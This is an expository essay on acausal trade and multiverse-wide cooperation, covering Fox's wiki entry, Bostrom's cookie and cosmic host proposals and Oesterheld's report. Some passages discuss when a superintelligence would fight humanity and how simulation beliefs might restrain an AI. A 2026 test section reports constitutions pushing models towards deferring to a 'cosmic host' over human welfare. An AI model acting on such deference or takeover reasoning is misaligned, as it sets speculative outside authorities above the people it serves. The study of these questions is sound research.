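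Alexander explained the idea with simulation, which is easier to picture. In his example, you play a prisoner's dilemma against somebody in another room, and you have a supercomputer that can simulate your opponent perfectly. He went on to speculate that civilizations in separate universes might simulate each other and end up sharing one set of values, and he published this on April Fools' Day so that he could say he was joking. Heinen (2022) nonetheless replied that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect, and that telling a simulated universe from a real one is a problem. An objection to simulation wouldn't rule out trade between agents that predict each other by proof, as FairBot does, but those programs can read each other's code.

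The editors also suggest that a superintelligence might expect to have partners because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so other agents will tend to acquire it. This is a reason to think that any agents elsewhere would become more intelligent, but it doesn't show that such agents exist.

### Where the partners might be

The entry covers all the usual settings, in which the agents may be outside each other's light cones, may be in different Everett branches, or may not know where the other is. The editors also allow for partners in worlds that don't exist, treating such worlds as a way of representing probabilities.

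In another setting, one agent lives in the other's future. This case is unusual because the earlier agent can affect the later one in the ordinary causal way. In LessWrong's reconstruction of the basilisk, Alice leaves money that Bob will receive. Bob can look up what she did, so only Alice has to make a prediction, and only Bob's side of the exchange is acausal.

### An agent that needs time and an agent that needs space

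Fox's worked example has two agents, T and S, and only two resources, time and space. T gets most of its value from time, and S from space. Each agent is a program that might run in an environment with plenty of time or in one with plenty of space. If T is in an environment with plenty of space, it can achieve little by its own standards, but it can run S, which could achieve a lot there. S can do the same for T in an environment with plenty of time.

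To decide whether T and S will trade, Fox assumed unlimited computing power and asked which of all possible programs in the language LISP would do best by T's standards, on average, over the environments where it might run. T and S trade if the best program for T runs S when T is misplaced and the best program for S runs T when S is misplaced.

The entry has no figures, so these are only an illustration. Suppose an agent produces 10 units of what it values in a suitable environment and 1 unit in the other. There is an even chance that both agents are well placed or that both are misplaced. Each agent can then expect:

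- If each works only for itself: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5
- If misplaced agents serve each other: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10

A misplaced T gives up 1 unit by serving S and receives 10 if S serves it in return, so T gains by serving S if it thinks the chance that S exists and reciprocates is above 10%. Civilizations A and B needed that chance to be above 50%, because each could gain only twice what it gave up. The example makes trade look easy mainly because each agent is so bad at using what the other needs.

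Assuming only two possible agents also makes the trade more favorable. Suppose instead that T has twenty equally likely partners, only one of which exists. If T serves S alone, it expects at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units in return for the 1 it gives up. If T divides its effort equally among all twenty, the one that exists will presumably do the same, and T will again get 0.5. But if all twenty exist and divide their effort this way, T receives 0.5 from each, or 10 in total.

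The editors acknowledge that when goals are complicated, an agent may be unable to identify any particular partner with a meaningful chance of existing. They recommend doing favours for each possible partner in proportion to the probability that it exists, and expect that what agents give and receive will balance well enough as intelligence increases. They give no argument for this, and the example with twenty partners suggests that the balance depends on how many of the partners exist. Armstrong later modelled how uncertainty about partners shrinks the gains from trade.

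### Whether the trade requires updateless decision theory

According to the entry, acausal trade is a special case of updateless decision theory (UDT), but the example so far doesn't support so strong a claim. The editors argue that an agent's choice is "strong Bayesian evidence" of what the other will do, and an evidential decision theorist could say the same. If T and S both exist and both are misplaced, T's choice to serve S is evidence that S will serve T.

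UDT makes a difference if each agent's placement is independent of the other's. There are then four equally likely cases, with T's total first:

| | Each works for itself | Misplaced agents serve the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Both well placed** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| **Both misplaced** | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| **Both have plenty of time** | 10, 1 | 20, 0 |
| **Both have plenty of space** | 1, 10 | 0, 20 |
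| **Average** | 5.5, 5.5 | 10, 10 |

The averages are the same as before, but in the fourth case T gives up its 1 unit and gets nothing back, because S is well placed and keeps working for itself. If T knows this and reasons evidentially, it will keep the unit. An updateless T will serve S anyway, because S would have served T if both had had plenty of time. This is Nesov's counterfactual mugging with S in place of Omega.

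One reader of the 2020 version thought that even a causal decision theorist would make the right choice if it expected someone to simulate its future self, but not if the simulation was of its past or present self. This is presumably because what it does now can still affect a later simulation.

### Cheating, and caring about what you will never see

Fox and his co-editors answer two objections. One is that an agent could cheat by backing out at the last moment. They reply that an intelligent enough partner would have predicted this.

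How accurate the prediction must be depends on the stakes. Suppose both agents are misplaced and S predicts T's final decision correctly with probability *r*, serving T only if it expects T to serve it. T expects 10*r* units if it serves S and 10(1 − *r*) + 1 if it cheats, so cheating is worse for T whenever *r* is above 55%. A superintelligence that knows T well should easily be that accurate, but one that has never had any information about T may not be.

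The editors also describe acausal trade as a pair of commitments, in which each agent binds itself to cooperate and has reason to think the other is doing the same. A binding commitment prevents an agent from cheating at the last moment, but the other agent can't see the commitment and so still has to predict it.

The other objection is that an agent has no reason to care about things it can never observe and may not even believe in. The editors respond that people care about distant strangers and the long dead. They add that a person may be upset to read that somebody has destroyed an archaeological treasure abroad, even if another report says the treasure never existed, and that many people grow attached to characters in novels.

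These examples show that such concern is possible, but a trade also requires it to be strong. Someone who cries over a novel would probably not give up much to improve the heroine's life. If T values a unit produced elsewhere only half as much as one it produces itself, S's 10 units are worth 5 to T, and T must think S is more than 20% likely to reciprocate. If T values units produced elsewhere only a tenth as much, it can't gain even if it is certain that S will reciprocate.

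### Disputes over the definition

The republished entry got a mixed reception. One reader called it "full of dubious assertions" and wrong in various details, and hoped to overhaul it after finishing a dissertation. The reader soon decided that this was too harsh, since the text was well organized and a wiki article might not have room for full explanations. Another liked much of the entry but agreed that it needed updating. A third thought acausal trade came down to ordinary expected value, with "acausal" meaning only that you are modelling parts of the universe you can't observe. No overhaul seems to have followed. The text on LessWrong today is nearly identical to the 2020 version, and recent edits mostly correct slips such as "change" for "chance".

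Armstrong separated "fully" acausal trade from the rest in 2019 because his simple way to break acausal trade worked on copies in different universes but failed on copies in neighbouring rooms, who would interact after making their choices. He still used "acausal trade" for both cases because he thought the term was already well established. One reader replied that the copies in neighbouring rooms would think mainly about their future dealings, so their cooperation was mostly not acausal. Another thought the phenomenon was the same in both cases and suggested calling the neighbouring-rooms version "pre-causal acausal trade".

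EA Forum editors have tried to fit the definition into a single sentence. The first version of the entry required only accurate prediction, so it would have included two old business partners. An editor noticed this in March 2021 and specified that the agents can't affect or communicate with each other. The current sentence no longer requires the agents to predict each other's decisions, only what the other wants. This is clearer, but it omits the hardest requirement, and the entry has no further text that explains it.

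Other writers prefer the word "coordination". Jermyn (2022), in *Humans do acausal coordination all the time*, gave voting as an example, as Leslie had in 1991. In his view, people who vote because democracy would collapse if everyone stayed at home are choosing for everyone who thinks as they do. He described dieting as coordination with your future selves. Hardly anyone who wants higher taxes volunteers to pay extra, and he guessed that this is because nobody can point to a large group of people who might make the same choice.

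Several commenters offered simpler explanations. They said that voting is normal while paying extra tax isn't, and that published turnout figures can encourage other people to vote next time, which is an ordinary causal effect. One reader suggested that habitual voters still coordinate in a sense, like rocks with "Vote" painted on them. Another objected that this stretches the original meaning, since two ants in an anthill aren't doing anything acausal either, and proposed that a choice should count as acausal only if the chooser accurately models what would happen if they chose differently and the result affects what they do, which probably isn't true of most voters.

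Jermyn's voters also aren't trading. They want the same candidate to win, whereas T gives up time-saving work of its own to provide something it has no use for. "Coordination" suits the voters better, but some LessWrong readers also prefer that word for agents that are unlike each other. One of them proposed that two agents could both use a shared idea, much simpler than either of them, to decide what each should do. Prediction would be easier because neither would have to model the other in detail, but the agents would still have to settle on the same idea without talking to each other.

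In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi (2024) uses the broader term "acausal cooperation" for cases where agents across the universe gain by benefiting each other's values. Some writers now reserve "trade" for cases in which each party acts on the condition that the other reciprocates, and use other names when the parties' choices are merely correlated.

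## Working papers by Bostrom and Shulman on cosmic strategy

When Fox started his wiki entry in 2012, nearly all writing about acausal trade was in forum posts and comments. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, wrote a paper proposing the use of such trade to make an AI safer. Shulman, whose comments of June 2010 contain the earliest known uses of the term, published almost nothing on the subject.

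### Shulman's papers

The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* covers 2006 to 2019. None of its titles mentions an AI that restrains itself because of simulators or distant civilizations. The closest are *The Evidentialist's Wager*, a paper he wrote with Oesterheld and three others, and two LessWrong posts from June 2013 about Newcomb's problem. The list omits Shulman's unpublished writing, which apparently included "a giant folder of hundreds of blog post drafts".

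Some of Shulman's papers from 2010 come close to the subject. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't be sure of it. Whether it attacks depends on its chance of winning and on what it expects to get from cooperating, winning or losing. For example, if cooperating gives it 95% of what victory would, and defeat gives it nothing, it should fight only when its chance of winning is above 95%. Shulman suggested that if people couldn't build a reliably safe AI, they might at least build one whose demands they could easily satisfy. This is ordinary bargaining between parties who can affect each other, but Bostrom later used the point about easily satisfied demands in a proposal for acausal trade.

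Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, discussed whether an AI would become kinder as it became more intelligent. The AI might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They thought none of these likely enough to rely on unless people designed the AI with care. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarized a talk in which Fox explained that whether kindness is useful depends on other people's power to monitor, punish and reward. Humans may have no such power over a superintelligence, but somebody running it in a simulation would.

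Rolf Nelson, who had proposed deterring a rogue AI by promising to simulate it, co-wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) with Yudkowsky, Shulman and others. The abstract makes a general case for taking the risks seriously and doesn't mention simulation. Shulman's published work therefore offers little evidence of what he thought about acausal trade, and his comments are still the best source.

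### Two ideas in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought two related ideas to a much larger audience. The first was "anthropic capture", in which an AI that can't rule out being in a simulation may do what it thinks the simulators want, in case they reward it or switch it off. Elga's Dr. Evil and Nelson's rogue AI couldn't rule out being simulated either, but Dr. Evil had received a letter, and Nelson wanted people to make a public promise. Anthropic capture requires no promise or simulation, because the AI's own uncertainty is enough. Bostrom suggested that a line in the sand might restrain such an AI better than a thick steel door, even if no simulator existed.

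In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), Sotala and Yampolskiy divided technical proposals into external constraints on an AI's behaviour and internal designs that make it safe. Anthropic capture is hard to place in this scheme because the constraint may exist only in the AI's beliefs. Like Nelson's proposal, it works only if the AI thinks a simulation is likely enough to make behaving well worthwhile. The AI would also have to guess what the simulators count as good behaviour, and they might want it to do something ambitious.

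The second idea was the Hail Mary approach, named after the long, desperate pass that a losing team throws late in an American football game. Civilizations elsewhere may have built superintelligences with good values. If we can't work out how to do that ourselves, we could try to build an AI that does what those superintelligences would want. The AI would act on its best estimate of their wishes, so it wouldn't have to contact them.

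### From copying aliens to trading with them

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, began with the gap between the goals people can program and the goals they would want an AI to have. Making an AI calculate as many digits of pi as possible would be relatively easy, but a superintelligence with that goal would probably be dangerous. Following humanity's coherent extrapolated volition might turn out well, but nobody knew how to write it in code. He wanted something simple enough to program that still had some chance of an acceptable result.

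In the original Hail Mary, the AI copies the physical structures it thinks alien superintelligences would build. It can't know every detail, so it needs a measure of how close a copy is to the original. To us, a large human is more like a small one than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rate the cylinder as more similar.

A later version replaced copying with a hypothetical question. The AI imagines a message appearing in front of an alien superintelligence, describing the AI's situation and asking for a program to run. It then runs the program it thinks the alien would send. A considerate alien might send one that works out what the inhabitants of the AI's world want. If different aliens would send different programs, the AI could run them in sealed compartments and let them negotiate a joint proposal. For this to work, programmers would need to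 define "superintelligent agent" precisely enough for the AI to find some in its own model of the world, and they would need a way to specify what those agents would answer if asked.

Bostrom's new version used trade instead. A value is porous if it concerns what happens throughout an enormous volume but takes very little to satisfy in any one place, so that it leaves room for other values. His example was an AI that wants at least one "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file, in every Hubble volume, a region roughly as large as the observable universe. The AI can make its own cookie with almost no resources, after which nothing more it does in its own region will help. Superintelligences elsewhere can make cookies just as easily, and in return the AI does something they want in its region.

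This arrangement has an advantage over direct help. Aliens who wished us well would know nothing about the particular people on Earth, but they could use their influence to have our AI look after its neighbours, whom it knows a lot about.

Bostrom used the term "acausal trade" without defining it, and his references include no earlier work on the subject. He acknowledged that his plan would work only if such trade generally leads to cooperation, and added that a good future might require this anyway. Such cooperation is a large assumption. An AI that followed causal decision theory wouldn't give anything in exchange for distant cookies, so the designers would have to give their AI a suitable decision theory as well as a desire for cookies.

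### How many galaxies people might get

Designers can add a porous value to another goal. Let U<sub>1</sub> measure how well the AI achieves its main goal, and let U<sub>2</sub> be the share of distant AIs that make a cookie, from 0 to 1. If U<sub>1</sub> is not negative, the AI maximizes:

U = U<sub>1</sub>(1 + γU<sub>2</sub>) + εU<sub>2</sub>

The weight γ determines how much the cookies matter, and the tiny ε ensures that they still count when U<sub>1</sub> is zero. A separate formula for negative values of U<sub>1</sub> ensures that more cookies are always better. Bostrom set γ at 0.1, which makes cookies from every distant AI worth a 10% gain in the main goal.

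He then supposed that the designers had botched the main goal and built a paperclip maximizer. On its own, such an AI might refuse to trade, for example because it values only the paperclips it makes itself. With the porous value added, it still wants cookies. Say that it controls 100 billion galaxies, that U<sub>1</sub> is proportional to the number it fills with paperclips, and that no distant AI would make cookies without a trade:

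1. If 1% of distant AIs make cookies, U<sub>1</sub> counts for 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001 times as much.
2. The AI would give up as much as a thousandth of its galaxies for this, or about 100 million.
3. If the distant AIs obtain only 1% of that amount, they direct the use of 1 million galaxies.
4. If only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, their share is 10,000.
5. If those values have only 1% of the say in what these AIs do, people get 100 galaxies.

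(Bostrom's paper has a billion galaxies at the second step and therefore a thousand at the end, which is ten times what his formula gives.) People gain more if more of the distant AIs take part:

| Share of distant AIs that make cookies | Most the AI would give up | Galaxies for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 100 |
| 10% | 990 million | 990 |
| 100% | 9.1 billion | 9,100 |

Nobody has any evidence for the three guesses of 1%. If each were 0.1%, people would get a tenth of a galaxy, which could still contain billions of stars. Bostrom's argument depends on how little people need, and he cites Shulman's 2010 paper on this point. He also assumes that the remaining AIs would on balance be indifferent to us, since hostile ones could use the same opportunity to get our AI to do harm.

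Readers can check a proposal written as a formula, even down to a misplaced zero, which they could seldom do with the forum comments. But the existence of distant AIs and their willingness to trade are assumptions, and improving the formula would not make them more likely to be true.

### Recipes, filters and free riders

Most of the paper discusses what could go wrong. The cookie has to take few resources to make and be easy for us to program. Another civilization at our level should have trouble discovering the recipe, because it might make cookies without being able to offer anything useful in return. But a superintelligence must be able to guess it. Bostrom hoped for a somewhat obscure Schelling point, a choice that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. The guess needn't be exact, since a superintelligence could try a septillion different files.

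Bostrom explained why using the human genome as the recipe for the object an AI wants would fail to attract partners who resemble us. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody else can find the recipe. A universe large enough for others to have it also contains so many other species that almost any genome will be the recipe some AI wants used. A superintelligence could then make an object from almost any genome and expect to find a buyer, whether or not its makers were anything like us.

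The AI also needs a rule for adding up cookies. If it counts the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and superintelligences exist in only one volume in 10<sup>200</sup>, all the superintelligences together can hardly change that fraction, so the AI will ignore them. Counting the fraction of superintelligences that make a cookie avoids this problem but gives each one a reason to copy itself to increase its weight. They might use as many resources competing for influence as the influence is worth.

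A filter could limit the count to superintelligences that arose independently, so that none would gain by copying itself. Each could still increase its own weight by preventing others from arising, though this is a smaller problem. Bostrom considered excluding every AI that ours could affect in any way.

He also wanted filters to pick out human-friendly partners. Programming the criterion "has human-friendly values" is as hard as the original problem, so the filter has to use a simpler trait that tends to accompany those values. For instance, if AIs that began as brain emulations were friendlier than those produced by simulated evolution, the AI could count only cookies made by the first kind. Bostrom didn't endorse that example. Such a filter seems hard to test, since we have no alien superintelligences to compare.

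Having too many traders also causes problems. If too many distant AIs make cookies, each one's share of influence shrinks until it is worth only slightly more than the resources needed to make a cookie, and nobody gains from the trade. Bostrom proposed limiting the trade to a "catchment area" of the nearest superintelligences, by some measure of distance or similarity. Another problem arises when many AIs want cookies, because the kind our AI wants may exist anyway, and it can enjoy them without giving anything in return. For this he proposed an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if its maker would not have made it had our AI wanted a different kind. But the clause requires the programmers to define what would have happened otherwise, which was one of the difficulties that cookies were supposed to avoid.

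Bostrom briefly considered making an AI value things more the earlier they come into existence, so that it would need to trade with partners who lived before it. With the usual exponential discounting, however, improbable scenarios in which somebody existed extremely early would dominate the AI's decisions.

### Spreading the bets within one AI

The last part of the paper applies to AIs that never trade. If a small share of the universe would satisfy most of what people want, it matters more that an AI gives our values some weight than that it excludes all others. Bostrom therefore suggested mixing several candidate goals instead of choosing one. He compared this to mixing an AI's starting assumptions about the world, which reduces the risk of ruling out something true.

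Suppose we know that the value of the world depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but not whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If we choose one definition at random, we have an even chance of a worthless world. An AI that values both might find a structure that does both reasonably well. The mixture of values mustn't include anything evil, but adding a harmless one reduces the total value by at most a fraction. The case for mixing is weaker for people who think that every additional happy mind adds as much value as the one before, because for them that fraction is a real loss.

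### The cosmic host

In the 2014 paper, designers use distant superintelligences as a fallback. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argued that we might owe them something. The cosmic host is the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. It might consist of galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligences, the owners of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thanks Shulman, among others, for comments on the draft.

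Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. We may be in a simulation, physics may allow other universes, or our universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. We might also build a superintelligence that becomes part of the host.

Even if the host does not control every region directly, it can still influence the regions it does not control. It controls places that people elsewhere care about, and it can base what it does there on how it predicts those people will act. If they take this into account, they have a reason to do what it wants. This is how A and B traded paperclips for happy animals. Members of the host could coordinate with each other in the same way, and Bostrom suggests that this could produce something like norms.

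A newcomer might have a prudential reason to respect such norms, because the host's response could affect what the newcomer cares about. Bostrom also gives several moral reasons. Cosmic norms, or an idealized form of them, might be part of what morality is. Even if they aren't, there may be a moral reason to respect them, just as a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should probably leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, and a guest should follow the house rules even if they seem odd. If moral truth doesn't depend on anybody's agreement, entities that know far more than we do about nearly everything else are likely to know more about moral truth too.

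Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates and doesn't insist on getting its way. The host might even want us to build one, because a superintelligence could work out what the norms are and would have the power to follow them. The host might therefore dislike delays that raise the chance we never build one. Bostrom contrasts a leading developer that pauses for six months to check its safety mechanisms with a six-month worldwide ban won by opponents of AI. The developer's pause is limited because its competitors will eventually catch up, but the ban could become permanent.

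The host would also have some reason to hope that we succeed in giving AI human values. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI that shared our values would be easier to satisfy than one that wanted as many paperclips as possible.

### Objections to deferring to the host

Bostrom's argument has five steps. A host has to exist, its members have to agree on something, they have to care about regions like ours, their norms have to bind newcomers, and a superintelligence has to be able to discover those norms. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is about 17%. Bostrom allows for failure at several points, including a host whose members work against each other.

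The inference from power to obligation is also doubtful. If a rule holds only because someone can enforce it, a newcomer may be wise to comply, but the comparison to a guest following house rules no longer fits.

A more practical problem is that we don't know the norms. Bostrom concedes that without direct communication, our own moral thinking may be our only evidence of what the host thinks. He suggests imagining how a disinterested observer would see a question, and keeping resources available until we know more. This advice is sensible, but people can follow it without believing in a host.

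*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, reports further objections from AI models, raised in long conversations about Bostrom's paper between copies of the same language model and between different models. (ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the later name for Oesterheld's proposal, and ASI for artificial superintelligence.) Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 distinguished obeying aliens from obeying simulators. We might defer to powerful aliens out of prudence, it wrote, but discovering that we were in a simulation would force us to rethink what our values mean. It also described the whole idea as an escape from politics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro warned of a "False God Exploit", in which somebody could take advantage of the habit of deferring to the host.

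### Testing language models on the idea

The same post describes tests of whether written instructions could make a model favour the host. Its author started with 37 principles modelled on an early constitution Anthropic had published for its models. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six simulated delegates then proposed amendments. Five represented traditions such as Kantian ethics and consequentialism, and the sixth represented acausal coordination. A model combined the results into two constitutions, one giving the host 10% credence and the other 90%.

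The author tested models on 30 scenarios, which other models had written in the style of science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each, the model had to choose between human welfare, reducing suffering, and conforming to the host's norms. Most tests ran each scenario three times, giving 90 answers per condition.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 18% of the time, more than the Claude and GPT models did. The 90% constitution raised this to 35%, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards the host under the 90% constitution, or about three answers out of 90. Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but nearly all of that shift went to reducing suffering. GPT-5.1 chose the host less often than before.

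To find out what had moved Gemini, the author wrote a constitution with no aliens or simulations in it. This one told the model to choose policies that would be good for all similar agents to follow, much as updateless decision theory does. Three models moved further towards the host with it, in percentage points:

| Model | 90% constitution | Constitution without aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
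| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

The author takes this as a sign that Gemini was responding to the decision theory and not just to talk of the cosmos. On a separate set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, the 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory, which supports that reading. OLMo's answers moved the other way, so its choices in the scenarios may be just pattern-matching.

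Another possible explanation is the 90% constitution's absolute priority on preventing severe suffering, which the constitution without aliens lacked. In one scenario, an engine kept trillions of simulated beings in agony. Several models chose the host when they had no constitution, but abandoned it when given the constitution that was supposed to favour it. Qwen3-235B, an open model, argued that agents who accepted such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic coordination.

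The models also misread their instructions at times. In two panel discussions, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10% constitution expressed a 90% credence, even though the other models quoted the text to it, and in one it accused them of hallucinating. The author proposes a control that gives Gemini a constitution of similar length and structure but with subtly scrambled content. If Gemini still moved as far towards the host, the decision theory in the original text could not be the reason.

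## Multiverse-wide cooperation: the 2017 report and its successors

Bostrom's 2014 paper left trade with distant superintelligences to an AI. In August 2017, Oesterheld argued that people could already cooperate with distant civilizations themselves, without simulating anyone. The Foundational Research Institute, the predecessor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, published his 110-page report. He called the proposal multiverse-wide superrationality, borrowing Hofstadter's term "superrationality", and later writers renamed it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

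### From a large universe to a shared set of values

The argument begins with the size of the universe. Oesterheld used "multiverse" for any theory that implies a great many agents beyond our reach, even if they all live in one endless space. He cited Tegmark's statement that an infinite space is the simplest and most popular model in cosmology. Everett branches would also do, though in informal polls only 10% to 50% of physicists accepted them. Someone who gives a large universe a 50% chance should still act mostly as though it is real, he argued, because a choice matters far more if many other choices go with it. (People who want to raise average welfare have the opposite reason, since their influence on an average is greatest in a small universe.)

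Some of those agents must decide much as you do but want different things. Oesterheld expected this because a decision theory specifies how an agent should pursue its goals, not which goals it should have. He imagined twenty sadists playing a game like Hofstadter's in which the prize is hours of torturing a victim. If they reason alike, each does best by cooperating, as players who want money do. He also pointed to Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have very different values.

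Your choice must also be evidence about the other players' choices. If you help others because of this argument, that tells you only about agents who accept the argument, so it gives you no reason to cooperate with nineteen people who dismiss it. You can't exempt yourself either. A player called Dennis might like everyone to adopt the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the same reasoning would lead a player called Dana to a rule that exempts Dana.

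Oesterheld concluded that you should act on a compromise utility function, a weighted combination of the values of everyone who reasons this way. He argued against giving your own values extra weight. Suppose each of two agents can take 10 for itself or give the other 11. Both do better if both give, but an agent that counts its own values 20% more will take the 10, and so will its counterpart. He had no formal proof that biased weights always lose gains this way.

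He wanted weights that would give every participant the same expected gain. The obvious alternative, rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up, might require a millionaire to devote half her resources to a beggar's wishes for little in return, so she would have no reason to join.

### Correlation instead of simulation

In most earlier accounts of acausal trade, each party models the other and cooperates if the other does. This leads to the regress that FairBot escapes by proof. Oesterheld's scheme avoids this regress because participants don't have to model anyone in particular. They only need to know that others think about such problems the way they do. He therefore recommended the idea to people, whereas others had usually discussed acausal trade only for superintelligences.

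Multiverse-wide cooperation doesn't require agents to check on each other. In his invitation to comment on a draft, Oesterheld compared it to a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, in which you don't need to be able to find out what the copy did. Pretending to cooperate doesn't help, because if you only talk about cooperating, that is evidence that distant agents are only talking about it too, whereas on Earth you can sometimes profit by seeming generous.

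An agent can have a reason to help others who can't help it in return. Oesterheld gave the example of Luca, who believes that no computation can be conscious and therefore doesn't care what happens in universes that a computer could run. The inhabitants of those universes can do nothing for him. He still has a reason to help them if it requires little sacrifice, because agents whom he can't help are then more likely to help him. Drescher had made a similar point about favours between people. Luca can safely exclude only agents who would never cooperate in this way, because that rule doesn't exclude any cooperators.

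Knowing more about the other players can make everyone worse off. In another of the report's examples, you are about to post your answer in a game like Hofstadter's when a postal worker, who predicts players almost perfectly, tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so you defect, and the others do the same when they hear similar forecasts. You would defect even if you were told that everyone would cooperate. Players can avoid this by committing in advance to cooperate whatever they hear, which is one reason Oesterheld favoured updateless decision theories. In *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 collection of objections and replies, one contributor contrasts this risk from knowing more with classic acausal trade, where learning a lot about your partner helps.

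### Debts to earlier writers

Oesterheld had the idea after a conversation with Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse. He then discussed it at length with Gloor, Tomasik and Shulman.

Oesterheld's report opens with a version of Hofstadter's game with simpler payoffs. Each of twenty players can give $2 to every other player or take $5, so each gets $38 if all of them give and $5 if none does. Oesterheld also credited Drescher's book as a strong influence. Drescher had written about Everett branches there but hadn't connected them with cooperation. Bostrom came closer in 2014, when he suggested that if we decided to build AIs suited to trade, other civilizations might be more likely to do the same.

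Other writers had considered compromise between people with different moral views. The philosopher Toby Ord's paper *Moral Trade* (2015) is about exchanges between such people. For example, one person might give to a poverty charity in return for another giving up meat. Oesterheld didn't cite that paper, but he quoted Ord's remark that charities for and against gun control could both spend less on opposing each other and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik's essay *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2015) has a section on superrationality, but he updated the essay in October 2017, two months after Oesterheld's report, so the current text doesn't show how much of the idea he had before the report.

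### What a person would do differently

You can't send a distant civilization anything, so cooperating with it means changing what you do here. Oesterheld recommended giving more weight to values that many kinds of agents probably share, such as welfare, justice and freedom, and less to local loyalties, such as loyalty to the United States, which few aliens will share. He also advised against competing to shift people's values. If you care about suffering more than most people do, you might want to persuade others to worry less about nature and more about suffering. But if you do, people elsewhere who care about suffering less than most would probably campaign the other way.

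He also recommended helping other people to cooperate. Suppose two groups on Earth face the same prisoner's dilemma as civilizations A and B, and both groups' values are equally common in the universe. An outsider who adds up the payoffs gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. The outsider therefore has a reason to persuade either side to cooperate, even without caring about their dispute.

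Oesterheld thought the best steps might be indirect, such as doing more research, spreading the idea, and ensuring that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. Those AIs would be much better than us at working out what distant agents want. Most of his advice is sensible even if the argument fails, since people already have good reasons to make peace and to think carefully about their values. The argument matters more when it requires a sacrifice, for example when it implies that a utilitarian should promote goals other than welfare.

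### How strong the correlation has to be

Suppose there is only one other agent. Let *c* be what you give up by cooperating, *b* what the other agent's cooperation is worth to you, and *d* how much your cooperating raises the probability that it cooperates. An evidential reasoner should cooperate if *d* × *b* is greater than *c*. If each agent matches the other's choice 80% of the time, *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so *b* must be more than about 1.67 times *c* for cooperation to be worthwhile.

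With *N* such agents, the condition is *N* × *d* × *b* > *c*. Oesterheld gave the example of a billion agents who each become 1% more likely to cooperate, which means 10 million more cooperators. If *c* is 1, you need more than this many agents:

| Rise in each agent's probability of cooperating | If each cooperator is worth 1 to you | If each is worth 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100,000 |
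| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0.0001% | 1 million | 1 billion |

This makes cooperation look easier than it is, because *b* usually shrinks as *N* grows. If every agent has different goals, and each cooperator creates a value of *V* and divides it equally among all *N*, you get only *V*/*N* from each. The *N* cancels out and the condition becomes *d* × *V* > *c*, so a 1% rise is enough only if *V* is more than 100 times *c*. A large *N* helps if many agents share your values, because you gain whenever anyone helps any of them.

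But if many agents share your values, your choice is evidence about them too, and you would prefer them to keep their resources for those values. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred included this effect in an example for their 2024 explainer. Out of a million agents, 10,000 share your values and the rest want things you don't care about. Each can produce $1 of what it values, or $3 of value that it divides equally among all million agents, so that 3 cents goes to your values. Your choice raises the probability that an agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. Your values can then expect:

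- If you keep: $1 + 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 ≈ $21
- If you cooperate: $0.03 + 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03 + 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 ≈ $30

If both influences were ten times weaker, the totals would be $3.00 and $3.06, because the dollar you keep yourself would matter more. In a very large population that dollar is negligible, and all that counts is how your influence on strangers compares with your influence on those who share your values. Call this ratio *r*. If 1% of agents share your values and cooperating creates *V* dollars for every dollar an agent could have kept, cooperating is better when *V* × (0.01 + 0.99*r*) is above 1:

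| Value created for each dollar given up | Smallest *r* at which cooperating is better |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 66% |
| $3 | 33% |
| $10 | 9% |

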